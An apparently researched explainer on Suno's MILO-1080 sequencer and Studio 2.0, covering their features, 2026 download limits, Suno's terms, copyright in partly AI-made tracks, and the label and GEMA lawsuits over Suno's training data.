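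Studio 1.2, released in early 2026, added a tool for removing effects, support for different time signatures, and warp markers for stretching parts of a recording to fit the beat. MILO-1080 appeared in March as a separate program, and Studio 2.0 replaced the older Studio on 13 August.

There is no evidence that MILO-1080 was a trial run for Studio 2.0. In *Introducing Studio 2.0*, Phipps (2026) never mentions MILO-1080, even when he remarks on step sequencers, and he credits the release to a year of feedback from artists. Both programs have a synthesizer and accept MIDI, but most DAWs do too, so these similarities don't show that one led to the other.

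### The rock bar in Studio 2.0

MILO-1080 has no documented way to send a session straight to Studio, so the user has to export files and upload them. Studio accepts WAV, MP3 and MIDI. It's best to set the project to 120 beats per minute before uploading. A setting added later in 2026 can stretch uploaded audio to the project's tempo, but stems uploaded together keep their original timing, so uploading the four soloed tracks as a group should keep them aligned.

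The MIDI file goes onto a note track, where the user can draw, move and lengthen notes. This fixes bass notes that stop after one step. The user can enter new parts with a mouse, a connected keyboard or the computer's keys. Studio can also transcribe audio that the user drags onto a MIDI track, which helps if MILO-1080 supplied only a WAV.

Studio's wavetable synthesizer stores series of wave shapes and can move from one to another while a note sounds. According to Suno, it has oscillators, filters, LFOs and envelopes, so it can give the bass the plucked sound that SYN may not be able to produce.

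Studio also has sidechain compression, which turns one track down whenever another plays. In this bar, the kick can briefly turn the bass down on steps 1, 8 and 9 so that the kick is easier to hear. In MILO-1080, the user would have to make room for the kick with EQ, which changes the bass on every note.

Automation changes a setting over time along a curve the user draws. On the bass, a curve could raise the filter's cutoff from 220 to 880 Hz over eight bars, or a quarter of an octave per bar, brightening the sound before a chorus. Dubspot's *Suno Studio 2.0 Adds MIDI, a Synth, and Unlimited Stem Export* (2026) notes that exported mixes and stems include these changes.

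The chat bar takes plain-language requests to make an audio or MIDI clip, rearrange the song or build a new effect. In Suno's example, the user asks for a warm tape saturation with a wobble, then asks for the wobble to be slower. The finished effect has its own controls and works on other tracks. At launch, making an effect cost no credits, though Suno said it might charge later.

Phipps writes that text prompts, such as those typed into the chat bar, are good for inspiration but no substitute for a MIDI keyboard or a microphone, and that musicians need to turn a knob and hear the change at once. That is also a fair argument for MILO-1080's synthesizer and step grid.

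### MIDI as a prompt for new audio

A MIDI clip in Studio can also guide the music model. For example, the user could select the rock bar's five bass notes and ask for an upright bass. Unlike a synthesizer, which would play those notes exactly as written, the model generates a new recording from them. The recording might include the small slides and noises of a real player, but the model may also change a note or mistime it.

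At launch, Suno warned that new clips could fall slightly before or after the beat and advised users to check them against the metronome. In October, Suno's *Improvements to Studio* (2026) reported better detection of the first beat in new clips. Suno says another update that autumn made the conversion from MIDI to audio faster and more accurate. Neither announcement includes figures, so the metronome is still worth using.

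Since 4 November, users have been able to start a song from a MIDI file without opening Studio. They drop the file onto Suno's Create page and describe how closely the model should follow it. Suno suggests asking for a string quartet that uses the exact notes, or for something new developed from a short motif. The feature works on the Pro plan as well as Premier.

This gives a Pro subscriber a quick way to turn one bar into a full song, if MILO-1080 can export the MIDI. At launch, however, the feature ran only on v6-wild, the less predictable of Suno's main models, which is an odd choice for something that is supposed to follow notes exactly. The model also has to generate nearly all of the song, since a one-bar bassline contains no verse, chorus or melody.

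### MILO-1080 and Studio side by side

| Function | MILO-1080 | Studio 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | Step grid with probability and conditions | Note editor and live recording |
| Generated material | One sound per GEN track, patterns from the Idea Generator | Audio and MIDI clips from the chat bar |
| Synthesizer | Two oscillators, FM, filter, LFO | Wavetable, filters, envelopes, LFOs |
| Effects | Nine per track, no reverb | Reverb, sidechain compression and others, plus effects made by chat |
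| Arranging | Ten patches and a Song window | Timeline |
| Automation | None described | Volume, pan and effect settings |
| Audio export | Mixed WAV | Full song, selected range, all tracks or single stems |
| Plan | Pro, by most accounts | Premier |

Studio is the better place to finish a song, but its published features include nothing like MILO-1080's probability settings or Euclidean rhythms. Studio also requires a Premier plan, which costs $30 a month when billed monthly, three times as much as Pro.

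Studio 2.0 also can't load plugins in VST or Audio Units, the standard formats for third-party instruments and effects. Producers often own plugins worth hundreds of dollars and rely on them for their sound. Suno advertised WavTool's VST support when it bought the company, so the omission is a step back. The chat bar can build a simple replacement for a missing effect, but it can't load a sampled orchestra the user already owns. Producers who rely on such plugins are better off taking MILO-1080's files directly to Ableton Live or Logic.

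### Why Suno builds tools as well as models

Shulman gave a commercial reason in his interview with Sequoia Capital. He said "it's unclear how much moat exists in only a model", meaning protection against competitors. Google had begun to build music models. He said Suno's were "way better" at the time, but that Google could outspend Suno and would probably catch up. He therefore considered the product and its interface an undervalued investment.

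He was speaking about Suno's products in general and didn't name MILO-1080 or Studio, but his argument applies to both. A rival with an equally good model would still have to build the editor, the synthesizer and everything around them.

Google is already doing that. In February 2026 it took over ProducerAI, a music service that began as the open-source project Riffusion. *ProducerAI* (Roman, 2026) describes a feature called Spaces, in which users ask for new instruments and effects in plain language and share the results. Suno launched its chat-built effects six months later. Google renamed the service Flow Music in April and added song editing and stem splitting to Spaces in July, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google’s Flow Music adds song generation, editing and stem splitting to Spaces*.

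Google calls Spaces a tool for building "any custom instrument or music app". If that is accurate, a user could ask it for a 16-track step sequencer and get something close to MILO-1080's grid, so the interface alone may protect Suno from competition no better than the model does.

A user's library is harder for Google to copy. Someone with 200 Suno songs can search them in MILO-1080's CLIP mode and cut samples from them. To do the same elsewhere, they would first have to download the songs. Suno now limits downloads, to 20 a month on the Pro plan, so moving all 200 would take ten months unless the user paid for extra downloads.

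### Download limits and MILO-1080

The download limits took effect on 3 September 2026 and cover old songs as well as new ones. Free users get seven downloads for the lifetime of the account, Pro subscribers get 20 a month, and Premier subscribers get 60 a month. Unused downloads expire each month, and users who run out can buy more from Suno. A song counts once, no matter how often or in what format the user downloads it, and its stems don't count separately.

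Suno says its aim is to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Music Business Worldwide takes this to mean people who upload masses of generated tracks to streaming services, sometimes to collect royalties from artificial plays.

Premier subscribers can export from Studio without limit, in 32-bit audio at 48 kHz. Dubspot called this the practical reason to care about Studio that August. Unlimited export also gives heavy users a reason to pay for the more expensive plan, whatever its effect on fraud.

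It is unclear whether MILO-1080's exports count as downloads. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) exempts only Studio, and neither it nor the accompanying FAQ mentions MILO-1080 or Labs. On a strict reading, a WAV from MILO-1080 is a file leaving the platform and should count. But the rules define a download as one song, and a drum loop may never appear in the user's library as a song. If the browser creates the WAV on the user's computer, Suno may not record a download.

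Suno has a reason to count these exports. A CLIP region might be long enough to hold a whole song, in which case users could easily get around the limit if exports didn't count.

The answer matters most to a Pro subscriber who wants separate tracks, because exporting all 16 one at a time could use 16 of the month's 20 downloads. If Suno treated them like the stems of a song, they would use only one. The safest approach is to export one track first and check how many downloads remain. Upgrading to Premier wouldn't remove the uncertainty, because the loop still has to be exported from MILO-1080 before it can be used in Studio.

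## Releasing a track made with MILO-1080

Suppose a Pro subscriber made a track in March 2026 and now wants to sell it. The drums play the rock bar's hand-programmed pattern, using a snare from GEN and kick and hi-hat recordings from the user's computer. The bass comes from the built-in synthesizer, and the A minor melody comes from the Idea Generator. Suno may permit the sale even if the user has no copyright to enforce against people who copy the track. Whether Suno had the right to train its model on other people's recordings is a separate question.

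### What Suno's terms allow

Suno's current terms took effect on 3 September 2026. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* quotes a clause in which Suno gives Pro and Premier subscribers "all of its right, title and interest" in any output that Suno owns and that came from their submissions. The clause transfers no copyright in the snare if nobody owns one.

According to Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*, a lawyer's guide to the new terms, subscribers may sell output or otherwise use it commercially only if they download it through a channel Suno approves and within their download allowance. They keep that permission after cancelling their plan. The terms forbid recording the browser's sound with other software.

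This makes the uncertainty about MILO-1080's exports more serious. It is unclear whether a WAV exported from the sequencer counts as one of the month's downloads, and also whether the export button is an approved channel. It probably is, since Suno built it, but Suno's rules describe downloading songs from the library. A written answer from Suno support would be worth having before a commercial release.

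The download condition is new. Before September, Suno's *What rights do I have with a paid subscription?* gave commercial rights to songs "made while subscribed" and listed downloading as a benefit. Suno described the September terms as a clarification. The blogger VCG (2026) objects in *Suno's September 2026 Terms of Service* that this word understates a real change, and a comparison of the two texts supports the objection. A user who exported the WAV in March while paying for Pro is in the best position, but a user who left the track in the browser has to export it under the new rules.

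Suno does not seem to have published separate terms for Labs. Wieduwilt wrote that GEN sounds follow the same terms as anything else generated with Suno. That is the natural reading, though he cites no clause for it.

Suno's terms distinguish between users' input and the service's output, and users keep their rights in their input. A drum pattern that a user enters in the grid looks like input. The bass is harder to classify because the user chose every note and setting, but Suno's synthesizer produced the sound. If Suno counts the whole WAV as output, its conditions for output apply to all of it. Users can avoid the problem by exporting the notes as MIDI and rebuilding the bass in a DAW.

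Some sounds are off limits for a commercial track:

- **Free-plan songs.** Suno's *If I subscribe, can I distribute songs from my free plan?* warns that subscribing later does not clear them by default. A snare cut from one in CLIP would presumably carry the same restriction.
- **Remixes.** Terms.Law reports that music made with Suno's remix features stays non-commercial, even on a paid plan and even after a permitted download.

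Suno's newer Platinum plan costs $120 a month. Suno advertises commercial rights for it, but the clause that transfers ownership names only Pro and Premier. This may be an oversight, but it could be costly for a Platinum subscriber who assumes they own their tracks.

In return, Suno receives a permanent license to use the content that users submit, including to improve its AI models. This could cause a problem with the kick and hi-hat, because commercial sample packs usually let buyers use the sounds in their music but not pass the samples on. Suno has not documented whether MILO-1080 uploads those files or keeps them in the browser. If it uploads them, the user may be granting a license that the pack's maker never allowed. The problem may not arise if the files stay in the browser.

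The user also bears most of the legal risk. Terms.Law found no promise from Suno to cover a subscriber's costs if someone else makes a copyright claim. The terms cap Suno's total liability at $100 or what the user paid in the last six months, whichever is greater. Six months of Pro cost $60, so the cap for Pro subscribers is $100. The cap for Premier subscribers is $180, and neither amount would cover much of a lawyer's time.

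### Copyright in each part

In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office's January 2025 report on AI concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. People can still claim copyright in their own material if it remains perceptible in the result, and in their creative changes to generated material or creative arrangement of it. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed the human-author rule in Thaler v. Perlmutter. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide how much human work is enough.

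Music usually carries two copyrights, one in the composition (the notes and rhythm) and one in the recording. Applied to this track, the rule probably gives the following results:

| Part | Who made the creative choices | Likely US protection for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Drum pattern | The user | Little or none, because the beat is so common |
| Generated snare | Mostly the model | None in the sound itself |
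| Synth bass | The user | The recording, and perhaps the notes |
| Melody | Mostly the Idea Generator | None, except in the user's own changes |
| Arrangement | The user | The selection and order of the parts |

Human work is not always enough for copyright. The user placed every hit in the drum pattern, but it is a basic rock beat that anyone can use, and the extra kick on step 8 hardly changes that. The user would have a stronger claim to a longer pattern with unusual fills.

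The snare fails to qualify for copyright for a different reason. The prompt "crisp hip hop snare drum" describes a sound without determining exactly what the listener will hear. Generating 30 snares and keeping the best one probably doesn't help much, because choosing a sound is not the same as shaping it. Trimming the snare and layering it with a recorded one adds some human work, but a sound this short leaves little room for creative expression.

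The user's copyright claim is strongest for the bass, because the user wrote the notes and set the oscillators and filter, with no generative model involved as far as anyone knows. Five notes may be too few to protect as a composition, but the user owns the recording, as with any other synthesizer. Other musicians could still copy the filter settings, since copyright does not cover a method of making a sound.

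The melody is the worst part to lose, because listeners are most likely to remember it. The user chooses a style, a key and a scale, but the Idea Generator generates the notes. Whether it uses a language model or random rules makes little difference, because the user did not choose the notes either way.

Stored patterns would complicate ownership. If a Suno employee composed the melody in advance, it has a human author and Suno might own the copyright. Suno could not then give exclusive ownership of the same melody to every user who received it. Suno also warns in its terms, in a passage quoted by Neon Music, that output "may not be unique across users". Producers would notice a shared melody much more than a shared snare.

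The obvious remedy is to edit the melody on the grid. A user who rewrites the second half with a new rhythm can claim that half, but moving one stray note adds very little. There is no fixed percentage of the melody that a user must change to have a claim.

Copyright can protect the arrangement even when it does not protect some of the parts. It is creative work to decide that the melody enters at bar 13, that the drums drop out before the last chorus and that the bass changes there. Anyone who copies the full track also copies the user's arrangement and bass. The protection is narrow, though, because someone who copies only the unedited melody may take nothing the user owns.

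To register the track, the user has to disclose any more than trivial AI-generated material to the Copyright Office and exclude it from the claim. The user could claim the bass, the arrangement and any edits to the melody. Snapshots saved before and after those edits would help prove what the user changed. Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026) traces the "authorship gap" in AI songs to the design of the products. A step grid narrows that gap because it lets the user write notes as well as prompts.

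The result may differ in other countries. Terms.Law cites a 1988 British law that gives copyright in a computer-generated work to the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. This law might cover the snare and even the melody, but no court has tested it on AI music.

### The American case against Suno

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in a Massachusetts federal court in June 2024 for training its models on their recordings without permission. Warner has since settled. Universal and Sony are still suing over 560 recordings, and on 18 September 2026 they filed a second case over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Terms.Law reports that the labels want up to $150,000 per work. At that rate, damages could reach $84 million in the first case and about $9 billion in the second, which is well above Suno's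 latest valuation.

The two sides agree on much of what happened. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno, in its October reply to that suit, admitted that it trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with the download tool YT-DLP.

ArtistDirect's *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack* (2026) reports that leaked files cover 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music, totaling 113,879 hours. The average clip is 3 minutes and 24 seconds, about the length of a full song. The files also contain instructions for collecting audio from Freesound, a library of short sounds that includes many drum hits. Suno replied that the leaked code was outdated and that it had trained on publicly accessible files. Nobody has shown which recordings, if any, influenced GEN's snares.

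The labels argue that Suno copied entire recordings to make music that competes with them. Under their theory of market dilution, large amounts of AI music reduce the value of human recordings even when no generated song copies a particular one. They also accuse Suno of bypassing the "rolling cipher" that YouTube uses to make its streams hard to download, which would be a separate violation.

Suno pleads fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without a license. Courts weigh, among other things, the copying's purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Suno argues that its models derived statistical patterns from the recordings as a step towards making new music. It disputes that the rolling cipher is the kind of protection the law covers. It also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, a defense against owners who try to extend their rights beyond what copyright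 gives them.

The court has not ruled on fair use, although Tech Times expected a decision in summer 2026 (*Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money*, June 2026). The deadline for motions that could decide the first case without a trial is now 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), so a ruling is unlikely before the second half of that year. Suno wants the second case paused until that ruling.

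Courts have disagreed about whether training other AI products on copyrighted material is fair use. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports that the publisher Thomson Reuters won in September against a company that had copied its material for training data. The ruling helps the labels, but it concerned a legal search tool rather than a generator of new works, and it does not bind the court in Massachusetts. In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted fair use for training on books, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies, so how Suno got its recordings could matter even if training on them is lawful.

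A defeat for Suno would affect the seller of this one track less than the damages suggest. Universal and Sony have not sued Suno's users. Terms.Law notes that a ruling against Suno's training would not prove that every output infringes. A record label would still need to link this snare to its recording. American law lets people imitate the sound of a recording as long as they do not copy the recording itself, and half a second of generated drum offers little evidence of copying.

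The melody needs more care, because an accidental match with a known song could infringe the copyright in that song's composition, regardless of the software used. Humming the melody into a song-recognition app is an easy check, but it won't catch every match.

### The German judgment

On 31 July 2026, a regional court in Munich, Germany, largely ruled in favor of GEMA in its lawsuit against Suno. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued over six well-known songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young".

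Suno had argued that its model contains only mathematical patterns, that the songs were not recognizable in its outputs, and that those outputs resulted mainly from users' prompts. It also said that American fair use covered the training and that the German court had no jurisdiction over it. But according to the law firm CMS, the court found that storing the songs in the model infringed copyright and that supplying them to users was a further infringement.

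The court's reasoning depended on memorization. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that fairly simple prompts could make the model reproduce the songs. The judges took this as evidence that the model contained copies of them, and decided that the European text and data mining exception, which permits some automated copying for analysis, did not cover those copies. DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026) adds that Suno must disclose its revenue from the infringement and pay damages, in an amount the court has yet to set.

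The ruling is not final. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* emphasizes that the court held the provider, not the user, liable for the outputs. That is somewhat reassuring for someone who only types a prompt, but selling a track that contains a recognizable melody is a separate act, and the seller could be responsible for it.

GEMA's argument applies poorly to a snare, because GEMA represents songwriters and a single drum hit contains no song. It would apply much better to a long GEN loop with a tune.

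### The licensed models and the March snare

Warner settled with Suno on 25 November 2025, and the two companies agreed to develop licensed models. Artists can opt in to the use of their names, voices and compositions. BMG and Believe have since partnered with Suno too. Axios reports that rights holders receive a share of revenue under the agreements, on terms that Suno won't disclose. The American Federation of Musicians has sued Warner and Universal over the money from their AI settlements.

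Chief product officer Jack Brody told Axios that Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and data from its users. In September, Suno was still adding music from BMG and participating Believe artists. Suno also used technical lessons and information about listeners' preferences from its earlier models.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music. Brody's description suggests how such an argument could work. If the user data includes songs that the older models generated, v6 may have learned indirectly from the recordings those models were trained on. No court has decided whether that would make v6 unlawful.

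Licensed training also doesn't stop disputes about imitation. Brody said Suno blocks prompts for a song in the likeness of a known artist. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians, who are suing Suno for exploiting their identities, dispute this. According to *수노 v6 “라이선스 음악만 학습” 내세웠지만…이름 넣자 스타일 모방곡 나왔다는 주장* (송, 2026), they claim in their amended complaint that entering the name of the producer Carl Craig in v6 yields Detroit techno, the style he is known for. Suno denies imitating musicians' styles. A MILO-1080 user can avoid this dispute by describing the snare without naming a drummer or producer.

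None of these deals applies retroactively to the snare from March. Contrary Research dates Suno's newest models at the time, v5 and v5.5, to September 2025 and March 2026. The model GEN used in March, whichever it was, came before the licensed generation. Suno still permits the sale of the track, but its permission can't bind Universal, Sony or GEMA. New claimants are also still suing Suno. Chen (2026) reports in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* that the music publisher Round Hill sued in August, and the owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music followed in November.

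A step sequencer makes the questionable snare easy to replace. The user can put a recorded snare on the same two steps and leave the rest of the track alone, whereas someone who generated an entire song in March has no fix this easy. If GEN now runs on v6, generating a new snare with it would reduce the doubt about training data but not remove it.

### Distributors and streaming services

Even with Suno's permission, the user needs a distributor to accept the track. In April 2026, Believe, which owns TuneCore, a distributor that many independent musicians use, blocked music made with Suno. It reversed course and became a Suno partner in September, so it may now accept a track that it would have rejected in the spring. Other distributors set their own rules, and some ask users to certify that they hold all the necessary rights. Suno may give the same snare to someone else, so the user should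 be careful about promising exclusive rights.

Streaming services are under pressure from mass uploads. According to Deezer figures from July 2026, cited by VCG, fully AI-generated tracks at times made up more than half of the service's daily uploads but only 1 to 3% of listening. As many as 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, and Deezer withholds royalties for fake plays that it detects. A track made with MILO-1080 is only partly AI-generated, so it falls outside those statistics, but a service's detection software could still misclassify it.

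Spotify announced in September 2025 that it would support credits showing whether AI contributed to a song's vocals, instruments or post-production. In January 2026, Bandcamp banned music made wholly or substantially with AI. Suno's help page on paid rights lists Bandcamp as a place to sell an album, but a fully generated album would break Bandcamp's rule. The rule probably allows a hand-programmed track with one generated snare, but it is less clear whether it allows a track with an unedited melody from the Idea Generator.

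Terms.Law also describes the labeling duty under the EU's AI Act too broadly. The Act requires companies such as Suno to mark generated audio in a form that software can detect. For music, people who use these systems mainly have to disclose deepfakes, such as a convincing imitation of a real singer, and a drum hit is not a deepfake. The seller must still leave Suno's marks in place, because Suno's terms prohibit removing watermarks or metadata to hide where the audio came from. The terms allow ordinary editing and conversion to another format.

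If a distributor's form asks about AI, the accurate answer for this track is that AI generated the snare and Suno's software wrote the melody. The drum pattern, bass and arrangement are the user's own.
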